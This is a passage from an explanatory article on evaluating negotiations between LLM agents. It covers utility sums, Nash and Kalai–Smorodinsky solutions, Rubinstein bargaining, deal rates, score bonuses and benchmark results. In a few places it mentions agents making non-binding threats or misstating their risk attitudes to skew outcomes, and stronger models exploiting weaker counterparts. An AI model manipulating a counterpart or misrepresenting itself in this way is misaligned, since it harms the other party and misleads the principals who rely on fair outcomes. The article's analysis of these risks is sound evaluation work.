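Differences in belief cause more trouble. Mongin and Pivato present an impossibility result for two people who each rank uncertain prospects by their own probabilities. If the two people's utilities differ and they rank at least one pair of prospects alike, a principal can meet Harsanyi's conditions only if their probabilities are the same. When beliefs differ, unanimity is also a weaker reason for the principal to share the agents' preference, as with the two launch agents' bet on demand.

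*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) recommends trying to unify the probabilities, particularly when whoever combines the preferences is better informed than the principals. A company can do this by pooling what its agents know, but independent principals may refuse. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers one AI system serving two principals with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto efficient by both principals' own estimates only if the weight on each principal's utility changes in proportion to the probability that principal gave to what the system later observes. Fixed weights are therefore right only if the principals have the same beliefs. For example, if the principals start with equal weights and give strong demand probabilities of 90% and 10%, the weights become 9 to 1 once the system observes strong demand.

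Many critics object on grounds of fairness. If two parties have equal claims to something that only one can have, a coin toss may seem fairer than giving it to either. But a ranking by expected utility can never put a lottery above both of its outcomes. A commenter raises this problem under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about building an AI system that serves many people. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) explain that many readers took Harsanyi’s theorem as bad news because it severely limits how much priority a principal can give to the worst-off.

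The forum post replies that adding a separate term for equality risks a choice that everyone thinks is worse. Hall and colleagues give an example using the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, which ranks costs of 3 and 3 above costs of 1 and 2, although both parties' costs are higher. A company shouldn't care about equality between two programs as such, but it may care about the workloads of the people in the two departments.

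### When the sum is the firm's profit

The sum works best when the utilities are amounts of money inside one firm and together cover every cost and benefit. Suppose the company replaces the agents' point scores with departmental accounts, in thousands of dollars, and charges the expected cost of break-ins to engineering. Under the Even plan, sales has 150 and engineering has −80, including 40 in expected break-in costs, for a total of 70, which equals V. The security test costs each department 5 and removes the risk, so under the Tested plan sales has 145 and engineering has −45. The total is now 100, which correctly ranks the Tested plan above the Even plan.

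A transfer can also give both agents a reason to accept the test. Engineering gains 35 from the test and sales loses 5, so engineering can offer sales 20 to accept it. Sales then has 165 and engineering has −65, which leaves both better off than under the Even plan. The total is still 100 because the transfer cancels. The weights have to be equal for this to work. If a dollar in sales counted as $1.20 and a dollar in engineering as $1, moving $100 from engineering to sales would appear to create $20.

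The accounts must not count anything twice. If both departments take credit for the same $20,000 order, the sum would justify spending up to $40,000 to win it. The firm must also be indifferent to risk over the amounts involved. Finally, a dollar must be worth the same to the firm in either department, which may not be true if one has run out of budget.

Between separate firms, the payment still cancels out of the total, but neither firm has the total as its goal. Liang and Xu measured the share of the joint surplus, an efficiency ratio in money that would be the right score for a company that owned both the buyer and the supplier.

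### A trade in which an even split wastes a quarter

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* includes a bargaining task in which the fair-looking deal is inefficient. Two agents divide 100 units of A and 100 units of B. Agent 1 values each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and agent 2 has the opposite values. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150, for a total of 300. If agent 1 takes all of A and agent 2 all of B, each gets 200, for a total of 400. The even split therefore has an efficiency ratio of 75%.

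If agent 1 receives a units of A and b units of B, the total is

2a + b + (100 − a) + 2(100 − b) = 300 + a − b.

Giving everything to agent 1 also yields 300, so the sum can't be used to tell that deal from the even split. The worst way to hand out all the goods, with each agent getting only what it values less, still yields 200, or 50%. Dividing each good at random gives 75% on average, so a ratio of 75% means the agents gained nothing from their different tastes.

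The trials used two Llama models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, with 30 negotiations per condition. The agents either talked freely, followed a fixed message format, or followed the format while a program checked their messages:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B, mean efficiency of deals | Llama 4 Scout, mean efficiency of deals |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% | 76.1% |
| Fixed format | 75.8% | 83.5% |
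| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% | 82.8% |

With the valuations above, 83.5% corresponds to a − b = 34, for example 67 units of A and 33 of B for agent 1. That is about a third of the possible improvement over an even split. The conversion is rough because the benchmark also varies the valuations. The study doesn't report how many agreements were even splits, so an average near 75% could come from many even splits or from a mixture of good and bad trades.

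The trials also did not pair different models, though agents that belong to different firms usually run on different models. In a task with three agents, only one of 24 attempts ended in agreement. In a separate auction task, all 60 trials gave the item to the bidder who valued it most, for an efficiency of 100%. Yet the winning bid matched the bidder's true value in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout and in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The efficiency ratio does not reflect that difference because it depends only on who gets the item.

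### Scoring the same deals by sum, minimum and product

Besides the sum, some benchmarks report the lowest utility any agent receives and the product of the utilities or gains. Utilities of 4 and 4 have the same sum as 2 and 6, but a higher minimum and a higher product.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, applied all three to a benchmark from 2024. Six parties negotiate over a construction project with five issues and 720 possible deals. Each party scores deals out of 100 and has a minimum score it will accept. A final proposal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

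The researchers plotted the three measures over time for one weak model and one strong one. The sum fell during the weak model's negotiations and rose slightly during the strong model's, and the minimum and the product largely followed it. Two models are too few to show whether the choice of measure would change a ranking. The rankings did change with the game and with the number of parties that had to be satisfied:

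| Model | Base game, at least five parties | Base game, all six | Game 3, at least five parties | Game 3, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 5% | 55% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Mistral-Small did much better than GPT-4o mini in the base game but failed every run of game 3. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the 5-point differences mean little, but a fall from 80% to 0% is not due to chance.

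The games also differ in how easy it is to satisfy everyone. In the base game, 12 of the 55 deals acceptable to at least five parties suit all six (22%). In game 3, 35 of 55 do (64%). Qwen2.5-72B reached 17 acceptable deals in the base game, and none suited all six parties. Picking acceptable deals at random would have produced that result less than 2% of the time, so its agents seem to have regularly settled at one party's expense. The sum can still be high in such cases, because large gains for five parties can outweigh the sixth party's loss.

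The three measures also usually agree in larger comparisons. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) places models in six types of two-player game, and the measures rank the same outcome highest in 90% of scenarios. All the exceptions are games of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. In these games, mutual cooperation often ties for the highest sum with an outcome in which only one player gives way, but it alone scores highest on the other two measures.

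On the 160 buying and selling tasks in *From Chats to Markets*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first by all three measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on each, with a sum of 0.43 against 0.41, out of 1. GPT-5.4 leads on the benchmark's own overall score, which also takes into account its lower timeout rate.

When the three measures agree, the choice between them matters less, but their agreement is no evidence that any of them matches V. All three rise when every agent's utility rises, so they all rank the Even plan above the Tested plan, by 10 to 8 for the sum, 5 to 4 for the minimum and 25 to 16 for the product.

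## The Nash bargaining solution: judging how the gains are divided

The sum of the agents' utilities doesn't show how the gains are divided, but the *Nash bargaining solution* takes the division into account. It is the individually rational plan with the highest product of surpluses,

N(x) = s₁(x) × … × sₙ(x), where sᵢ(x) is agent i's surplus.

Reaching no deal is worth 0 to both launch agents, so the products of their gains are 9 × 2 = 18 for the Sales plan, 5 × 5 = 25 for the Even plan, 4 × 4 = 16 for the Tested plan and 3 × 3 = 9 for the Thin plan. The Even plan has the highest product. Replacing it with the Sales plan would multiply the sales agent's gain by 1.8 and the engineering agent's by 0.4, so the product would fall by 28% (1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72). By this standard, halving one agent's gain is justified only if the other's more than doubles.

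The evaluator has to exclude plans that are not individually rational before multiplying, because the product of two losses is positive. A plan that left the agents 6 and 5 worse off than no deal would otherwise score 30 and beat the Even plan.

### Four axioms and a product

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not start from a product. Nash imagined two rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and wrote down conditions that the result of their bargaining should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, restates them as four axioms:

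- *Pareto efficiency*: no available plan dominates the chosen one.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two agents leaves the available utilities and the disagreement point as they were, both agents get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some plans drop out but the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice.

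Maximising the product is the only rule that satisfies all four. The proof assumes that the agents can also agree on lotteries between plans. In the launch, the best lottery gives a 5/24 chance (21%) of the Sales plan and otherwise the Even plan. The agents' expected utilities are then 5.83 and 4.38, and their product of 25.5 is the highest that any plan or lottery offers. The proof shows in four steps that the axioms lead to this point:

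1. Divide each agent's utilities by what it gets at this point, so that the point becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, this does not affect the choice.
2. No available pair of utilities now adds up to more than 2. The Even plan becomes (0.86, 1.14) and the Sales plan (1.54, 0.46), which both add up to exactly 2, and the other plans add up to less. This holds in every bargaining problem. If some pair added up to more than 2, a lottery with a small chance of that pair and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1, although (1, 1) has the highest product.
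3. Add imaginary plans until the set is symmetric and still contains no pair that adds up to more than 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the choice from this larger set is (1, 1).
4. Take the imaginary plans away again. The point (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it remains the choice.

The company would not want this lottery, because it is worth $67,900 to the company on average and the Even plan is worth $70,000. An evaluator with a fixed list of plans can still pick the one with the highest product, but the theorem no longer proves that this is the only acceptable rule. If one deal were worth 9 to the first agent and 2 to the second, and the only other deal reversed those values, choosing either deal would treat the agents asymmetrically.

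Without the symmetry axiom, the evaluator may raise each agent's surplus to an exponent that reflects that agent's importance or bargaining power. If the exponents add up to 1, the Sales plan beats the Even plan once the sales agent's exponent exceeds about 0.61.

### What rescaling leaves unchanged, and what it doesn't

Multiplying the engineering agent's utilities by 3 changed which plan had the highest sum. It also triples every product, to 54, 75, 48 and 27, so the Even plan still has the highest product.

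An example from Nash shows that the rule does not aim for equal utility gains. Bill and Jack barter small possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the exchange the rule selects raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. This doesn't mean Bill did better, because the two men's utility scales are unrelated. If both measure utility in money and can pay each other, they instead make the exchange with the highest total gain, which is 18. The payment that maximizes the product of their gains then leaves each with 9.

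Scale invariance covers only multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them. A change in the agent's attitude to risk changes its utilities in other ways, and can alter the outcome even if the agent still ranks all plans with certain results in the same order. Kıbrıs describes the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more cautious and its utility is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. In general, an agent does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

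This gives each side a reason to pretend to be bolder than it is. An evaluator should therefore compute the utilities from the objectives that the principals wrote, and not from what the agents said about themselves while bargaining. No useful rule avoids the problem by relying on rankings alone. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, with two agents and lotteries excluded, a rule that depends only on their rankings must either favour one agent completely or always choose no deal. (The proof needs a continuous range of plans. With a short list, other rules exist.)

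### Fixing the no-deal point

Suppose the old schedule were worth 4 to the sales agent instead of 0. Its gain would drop to 5 from the Sales plan and to 1 from the Even plan. The Sales plan would then win with a score of 5 × 2 = 10, against 1 × 5 = 5 for the Even plan. The Tested plan would score 0, and the Thin plan would no longer be individually rational. The Sales plan overtakes the Even plan once the sales agent's no-deal utility passes 2⅓.

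Making the no-deal outcome worse for the other side has the same effect. If the sales agent could lower the engineering agent's no-deal utility from 0 to −2, perhaps by threatening to withhold customer reports, the Sales plan would have the higher product of gains, 9 × 4 = 36 against 5 × 7 = 35. An evaluator who took the disagreement point from the agents' messages would then call a lopsided deal fair because one agent had made a threat.

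In the model in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each player first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that the model's conclusions are meaningful only if the players are bound by their threats. A threat made in a chat between two language models is rarely binding. If both agents work for one company, management sets the procedure for a deadlock, and the evaluator can take the disagreement point from that procedure before reading any transcript. If they work for separate firms, the evaluator can use evidence from outside the talks, such as a written offer from another supplier.

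If there is no such evidence, *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) offers two alternatives to the threat model. One is the utility each party could guarantee itself even if the other tried its best to hurt it. The other is a *focal equilibrium*, a stable way of acting that both would naturally expect if there were no agreement, such as carrying on as before.

An agent's alternative elsewhere is not always the right disagreement payoff either. Suppose the sales agent gets 0 while the talks are stuck but could quit and earn 4 from another project. If the evaluator enters 4 as the disagreement payoff, the Sales plan wins. But the Even plan gives the sales agent 5, so it would not quit, and the engineering agent has no reason to offer more. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) concludes that such an option affects the deal only if the bargainer would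 otherwise take it, and the experiment supported this over the usual approach of entering the option as the disagreement payoff. If the other project were worth 6, the sales agent would reject the Even plan, and only the Sales plan would be acceptable to both. The evaluator should therefore ask separately what each agent gets while the talks are stuck and what it gets by leaving them.

### Two other ways to divide the gains

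Economists have proposed other rules that replace one of Nash's axioms. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* divides each agent's gain by the most that agent could gain from any individually rational plan, then picks the plan whose smaller fraction is largest. In the launch, the most the two agents can gain is 9 and 5 respectively. The Sales plan gives them 100% and 40% of those maximums, and the Even plan gives them 56% and 100%, so the rule picks the Even plan. The *egalitarian solution* picks the plan whose smaller gain is largest. This is also the Even plan, where the smaller gain is 5, compared with 2 in the Sales plan.

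The rules come apart when the agents can agree on a lottery between the Sales plan and the Even plan:

| Rule | Chance of the Sales plan | Sales agent's gain | Engineering agent's gain | Value to the company ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 70.0 |
| Nash | 21% | 5.83 | 4.38 | 67.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 43% | 6.70 | 3.72 | 65.7 |
| Highest sum | 100% | 9.00 | 2.00 | 60.0 |

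The company does best under the egalitarian rule here, but only because the Even plan happens to be worth more to it than the Sales plan.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with the requirement that an agent never lose when the available set grows without changing the other agent's best possible result. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the company offers engineering more staff under the Sales plan, raising engineering's utility from that plan from 2 to 3. With lotteries, the Nash solution now gives a higher probability to the Sales plan, and engineering's expected utility falls from 4.38 to 3.75, although the only change was an improvement to one of its options. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, engineering's expected utility rises from 3.72 to 3.95.

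The drawback of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that a plan nobody would choose can affect the result, as it can when an evaluator adds up rescaled utilities. Suppose engineering could hand its whole budget to sales, a plan worth 20 to sales and 0 to engineering. The best possible gain for sales is now 20, and the Even plan gives sales only 25% of that. The Sales plan gives the two agents 45% and 40% of their best possible gains, so the rule now favours it if the agents have to choose one plan from the list. The Nash product of the new plan is zero, so the Even plan still has the highest product. Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can answer that sales is giving up more than before and so has a stronger claim.

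The egalitarian rule is safer for the agents because no one loses when more agreements become possible. But it gives up scale invariance. If the engineering agent's utilities are multiplied by 3, the smaller gain is 6 under the Sales plan and 5 under the Even plan, so the rule picks the Sales plan. Like the sum, it needs gains to be measured on a common scale, so it works better for departments that measure gains in dollars or hours than for agents that rate plans out of ten.

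### Rubinstein's model: how patience divides the surplus

Nash's axioms describe the outcome of bargaining but not the process. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process as a sequence of offers. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus of 1, and after each refusal they wait a round before the next offer. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ₁ for player 1 and by δ₂ for player 2, where both discount factors lie between 0 and 1.

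A proposer has to offer the other player just as much as that player would get by refusing and making the next proposal. If x is player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y is player 2's share when player 2 proposes, then

1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x,

which gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

This is the only equilibrium in which no player relies on a threat it would not want to carry out, and in it the players agree at once. If both discount factors are 0.9, the player who opens gets 53% of the gains. At 0.99 it gets 50.3%, so the advantage of opening almost disappears when delay barely reduces the value of the gains. A difference in patience matters more than who opens. With factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the more patient player gets 71% when it opens and 64% when the other player does.

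*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects this model to Nash's. It studies one version in which delay makes an agreement worth less to the players and another in which each refusal may end the talks. As the loss from delay or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the equilibrium in each version approaches a Nash solution. With a risk of breakdown, the disagreement point is what the players get if the talks collapse. When delay reduces an agreement's value, the disagreement point is what they get if they never agree, and a more patient player gets more weight in the solution. If a year's delay makes an agreement worth 5% less to player 1 and 10% less to player 2, player 1 gets two-thirds of the gains.

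So Rubinstein's model predicts who will get what, but it doesn't show that the division is fair. It can explain why an agreement is lopsided, for example because one firm needed the goods urgently. Stated patience had a strong effect when Liang and Xu's agents negotiated, but this fits the model only in part. In the model, more patience never hurts a player, whereas their agents did not always do best with the most patient setting.

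The prediction also depends on details of the procedure, and Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein collect several examples. If each round costs the players a fixed sum instead of a percentage, and the first proposer has the lower cost, the first proposer gets the whole surplus. If two players can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both discount factors exceed 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. The same is true if three players take turns proposing and share a discount factor of at least 1/2. An evaluator who wants to know what rational agents would have done therefore has to model the actual protocol.

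### When the division matters to the principal

If the agents work for separate principals, the evaluator also has to judge how the gains are divided, since each principal cares about its own share. The Nash solution has advantages as a standard because it needs no common unit for comparing the agents' gains, leaves no agent worse off than it would be without a deal, and doesn't let a small improvement for one side justify a ruinous loss for the other. Nash described the solution as a fair bargain.

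There are good reasons to doubt that the Nash solution is fair, though. Someone who would be badly hurt by a loss is usually more cautious and has worse alternatives, and the solution gives that person less for each of these reasons. Kıbrıs notes another criticism, that two negotiations with the same utilities must have the same solution. Who needs the goods, who produced them and who made an earlier promise affect the solution only if they affect the utilities. A marketplace operator can reasonably use the solution to check whether one side's agent was out-negotiated, but it is a weaker basis for deciding what poor and rich customers should pay.

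When one company owns both sides, the division matters only if V depends on it. An even division doesn't indicate that a plan is good for the company, because the Thin plan divides the gains as evenly as the Tested plan does.

The division can still matter because people, rather than the agents, have to carry out the plan. An engineering department that gains almost nothing may postpone the work whenever something else comes up. Suppose the Sales plan is worth $80,000 if both departments do their part, but the company falls back to the old schedule, worth $40,000, if engineering does not. If the probability of that fallback is q, the expected value of the Sales plan is $80,000 − $40,000q, so the Even plan, at $70,000, is better when q is above 25%. The company should estimate q and include it in V, because the product of the utilities doesn't measure how likely the department is to deliver.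 If the company can't estimate q, a very uneven division is still a good reason to ask the people concerned before signing.

### Stronger models create more and take more

The division also depends on which models do the bargaining. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents allocated items, bargained over treaties, or decided together which projects to fund. The study varied how capable the agents were, how many took part (up to ten) and how far their interests conflicted. It measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and by how much text a model could use to reason before replying.

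More capable models raised joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker counterparts. The shift from fair to exploitative play happened among models already in use. Differences in capability had a steadier, milder effect in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. More room for reasoning did not reliably improve results. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that greater capability did not always help either when competition was strong.

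A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines exploitation using an index that compares the outcome with a fair reference. The reference is the Nash solution for items and treaties, and *Lindahl cost sharing* for shared projects, where each party pays according to how much it values a project at the margin. The signs of exploitation were strongest in the item and treaty games. When money for shared projects was scarce, the agents' main difficulty was coordinating on the same projects. Preliminary games with more than two agents suggest that stronger agents can keep their advantage and sometimes increase it by forming coalitions.

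The move from the Even plan to the Sales plan shows the same pattern on a small scale, with the total rising while the engineering agent's gain falls. Zhang and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an improvement for everyone. The finding gives a firm bargaining with outsiders a reason to buy the stronger model, but a company that owns both sides has reason to check which department has it, because a better model in sales could pull plans towards sales whether or not those plans score better on V.

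In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, a model's provider predicted who gained at whose expense more reliably than its capability rank did. However, they compared far fewer models than Zhang and colleagues, so their models varied less in capability. Copies of the same model also sometimes split the surplus unevenly in Liang and Xu's negotiations, so giving both departments the same model does not guarantee an even division.

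### Steering outcomes towards the Nash solution

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents a system that proposes a division without a negotiation. Its inputs are each agent's no-deal utility, budget and priority weight. The system is a *diffusion model*, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step until a plausible pair of utilities remains. In the last 25% to 40% of the process, each step also nudges the pair to increase the sum of the logarithms of the agents' gains, which is equivalent to increasing their product. Penalties discourage pairs that are infeasible or that leave an agent below its no-deal utility.

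Singh and colleagues tested the system on 25,000 artificial pairs of agents and on two collections of negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, the parties divide books, hats and balls. The score is the average product of the gains as a share of the average product at the Nash solution:

| Method | Artificial pairs | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
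|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the utilities directly from the data | 40% | 0% | 62% |
| Diffusion without guidance | 24% | 6% | 67% |
| Diffusion, one correction at the end | 51% | 6% | 66% |
| Guidance at every step | 59% | 46% | 88% |
| Guidance in the last steps | 99% | 54% | 89% |

Models that only imitated the recorded campsite deals scored close to zero. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the recorded deals, because people often settle early and leave gains unused. Waiting until the last steps to apply guidance helped most on the artificial pairs, where guidance also raised the share of individually rational results from 94% to 100%.

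Expressing the Nash product as a percentage of its maximum makes a shortfall look larger than it is. If two agents each get 74% of what they would gain at the Nash solution, the product is about 55% of the maximum. Taking the square root of that ratio recovers the 74%. For n agents, the evaluator takes the nth root.

The artificial pairs are the most reliable test, because a solver could compute the exact Nash solution for each. For the other two datasets, the guided results imply an average reference product of 0.5. This value follows from assuming, whatever the items are, that failing to agree is worth nothing and that the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1. Real items may not produce such a frontier. In the earlier trade of goods A and B, for example, the Nash solution gives each agent 200 out of a possible 300, or 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is 0.44, so the perfect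 trade would score only 89% against a reference of 0.5. The 54% and 89% in the table therefore don't show how much the campers or the players of Deal or No Deal could have gained. Singh and colleagues also chose each dataset's guidance settings using results on the test cases, which tends to make scores higher than they would be on new cases.

The output is a pair of utilities, such as 0.7 and 0.7, and someone still has to find a division of the firewood that produces them. The system also needs both sides' no-deal utilities and priorities. A company can supply these for its own departments, but a negotiator from another firm has good reason to withhold or misstate them.

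## Deal rates and deal bonuses

The *deal rate* is the share of negotiations that end in an agreement. Unlike the measures discussed so far, it requires neither V nor the agents' utilities, so a company can calculate it without knowing what any agreement was worth. It also seems to fit what a company wants when it automates thousands of small contracts, because an unsigned contract looks like unfinished work.

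Measuring a deal rate requires a clear record of who accepted what. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a reference to the market. Their agents therefore make and accept offers through separate commands and use messages only to persuade. Their deal rate counts every agreement, including those that lose money for one side.

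### When a deal is a success

If a buyer and a seller bargain only over the price of one item, and the buyer values it more than the seller does, every sale creates the same joint surplus, and the price only determines how they split it. A company that owned both sides could then use the deal rate as its score, because the rate would equal the average share of the possible surplus that the agents captured. If the buyer values the item less than the seller does, every sale destroys value, so the best deal rate is zero. Bergemann and colleagues therefore report the two kinds of case separately.

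Most joint plans have more than one term, so some deals are worth much more than others. Here are four imaginary teams that each negotiate the product launch many times. Whenever a team fails to agree, the company keeps its old schedule, which is worth $40,000.

| Team | Deal rate | Mean value per deal ($ thousand) | Mean value per negotiation ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always signs the Thin plan | 100% | 30 | 30 |
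| Always signs the Even plan | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| Signs the Tested plan half the time | 50% | 100 | 70 |
| Signs the Tested plan one time in ten | 10% | 100 | 46 |

The first team has a perfect deal rate, but the company would be better off with a team that never signed anything. Value per deal ignores how often a team reaches a deal, so it rates the last two teams equally, although one of them is worth $24,000 more per negotiation. The last column combines both measures by counting each failed negotiation as 40, so the third team averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. Extra deals help the company only if they are worth more on average than no deal.

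### Many agreements, about three-fifths of the surplus

AgenticPay, the benchmark in *From Chats to Markets*, shows that agents can have a high deal rate and still fall far short of a good result. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. The agents bargain over the price and over terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease, and each side keeps its priorities private. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, while others have several of each. Five models each played both sides, with a limit of 20 rounds.

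The agents seldom ran out of time. Timeouts ranged from 0.6% of negotiations for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 8.2% for InternVL3-38B, and negotiations averaged 3.2 to 6.6 rounds. But the agreed contracts created only 67% of the maximum joint surplus with Gemini and 57% with InternVL3-38B, and the other three models fell in between. The price cancels out of the joint surplus, so the agents lost this value by choosing the wrong terms or, in the larger markets, perhaps the wrong partner.

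Few contracts were both efficient and even. A contract counted as both if it was near the Pareto frontier and the product of the two sides' shares was at least 0.20. On the frontier itself, this allows a split of up to about 72 to 28. No model met both conditions in more than 8.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met them in 8.5% and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%, although Claude came near the frontier much more often (21.2% against 14.5%). About 60% of Claude's contracts near the frontier were therefore too uneven to count.

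All these averages cover only contracts that the agents agreed on. If failures and deals that left one side worse off than no deal count as zero, the average joint surplus falls to 54% for Gemini and 29% for InternVL3-38B. Timeouts alone would lower InternVL3-38B's average only from 57% to about 52%. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from deals that one side should have refused, which the timeout rate doesn't count.

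### A score with a bonus for closing

AgenticPay's main score, GlobalScore, includes a reward for reaching a deal at all. Let r_b and r_s be the buyer's and the seller's gains, each divided by the largest possible joint surplus. A valid deal in round t scores

0.99^(t − 1) × (10 + 80 × 4r_b r_s + 10).

The first 10 is a bonus for completing a deal. The middle term measures the deal's quality by the Nash product, scaled so that an even split of the full surplus gives 80. The last 10 is called an "efficiency bonus", but every valid deal receives it, so it is effectively a second completion bonus. Only the 1% discount per round rewards speed. A failed negotiation scores −15 × (1 − 0.99¹⁹), or about −2.6.

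| Outcome | Share of the possible surplus created | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First-round deal, full surplus, even split | 100% | 100 |
| First-round deal, half the surplus, even split | 50% | 40 |
| First-round deal, full surplus, all to one side | 100% | 20 |
| First-round deal, almost no surplus | about 0% | 20 |
| No deal | 0% | −2.6 |

An almost worthless deal therefore scores nearly 23 points more than a failure. Suppose one model always signs such deals in the first round and scores 20. In 40% of its negotiations, a second model creates half the surplus and splits it evenly, and it fails in the rest. The second model averages 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 2.6 = 14.4, so it ranks lower even though the first creates almost no value.

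*From Chats to Markets* uses the completion bonus to separate a poor deal from no deal and the discount to discourage stalling, because the Nash product alone can do neither. It weights the quality term much more heavily than the bonus so that agents put good terms ahead of mere agreement. It sets a moderate penalty for failure to discourage deadlock without making agents too risk-averse.

The first reason has some merit. The Nash product is zero both when one side gets the whole surplus and when the agents reach no deal, though a company that owned both sides would much prefer the deal. But even with the bonus, that deal scores the same as a worthless one, as the two scores of 20 show. A term proportional to the joint surplus, r_b + r_s, would distinguish them.

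The bonus and the discount decided the ranking of Claude and GPT-5.4. Claude's slightly higher Nash product gave it about 1.3 more points before discounting, but GPT-5.4 finished 0.8 points ahead because it timed out less often (3.1% against 7.5%) and needed about two fewer rounds. Scores varied by about a point between repeated runs, so the order of these two models is uncertain. Gemini's lead and the gap between the proprietary and open-weight models are much larger than this variation.

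In the launch example, the wrong team also gets the higher GlobalScore. The largest sum of the agents' utilities is 11, so the Thin plan gives each agent a share of 3/11 and scores about 44 if the agents sign it in the first round. The Tested plan scores about 62. A team that signs the Tested plan half the time and otherwise reaches no deal averages about 30, well below the 44 for a team that always signs the Thin plan. Without the bonuses and the penalty, the averages would be closer, at 21 and 24, but the team that always signs the Thin plan would still score higher. A better formula would not solve this, because the agents' utilities leave out the refunds and repairs that make the Thin plan a loss for the company.

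### Equal deal rates, unequal results

*TERMS-Bench* tests one side of a price negotiation at a time. The opponent is a program with a hidden price limit and fixed rules for making and accepting offers, and a language model only puts its moves into words. All 13 tested models faced the same 1,800 cases. In two-thirds of them, a price that suits both sides exists, and surplus means the tested agent's share of the range between the two limits:

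| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus per deal | Surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| Fixed rule, no language model | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini, which is much older and smaller, reached a deal in at least 95% of these cases. The deal rate shows GPT-4o-mini's weakness but hardly separates the other models. A simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer ties with Doubao for the highest deal rate, yet it earns little more than half as much as Claude.

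The differences in surplus per deal matter only to a principal on one side of the bargain, because they come entirely from the price.

An agent can gain more surplus without closing fewer deals. Bergemann and colleagues had five models bargain with each other in 15,000 negotiations. When trade was worthwhile, OpenAI's o3 had the highest deal rate as a buyer (98.0%) and as a seller (95.6%), and also took the largest share of the surplus in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had the lowest deal rate and surplus among the buyers.

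### MERIT: a buyer's score fitted to people's choices

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, score buyers on a benchmark called AgoraBench, which includes monopolies, deceptive traders and sales by instalment. Let m be the most the buyer is willing to pay, a the seller's first asking price, c the seller's cost and p the agreed price. The score is

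MERIT = 1.01 × (m − p)/(m − c) + 0.88 × (a − p)/(a − c) + 1.10 × A.

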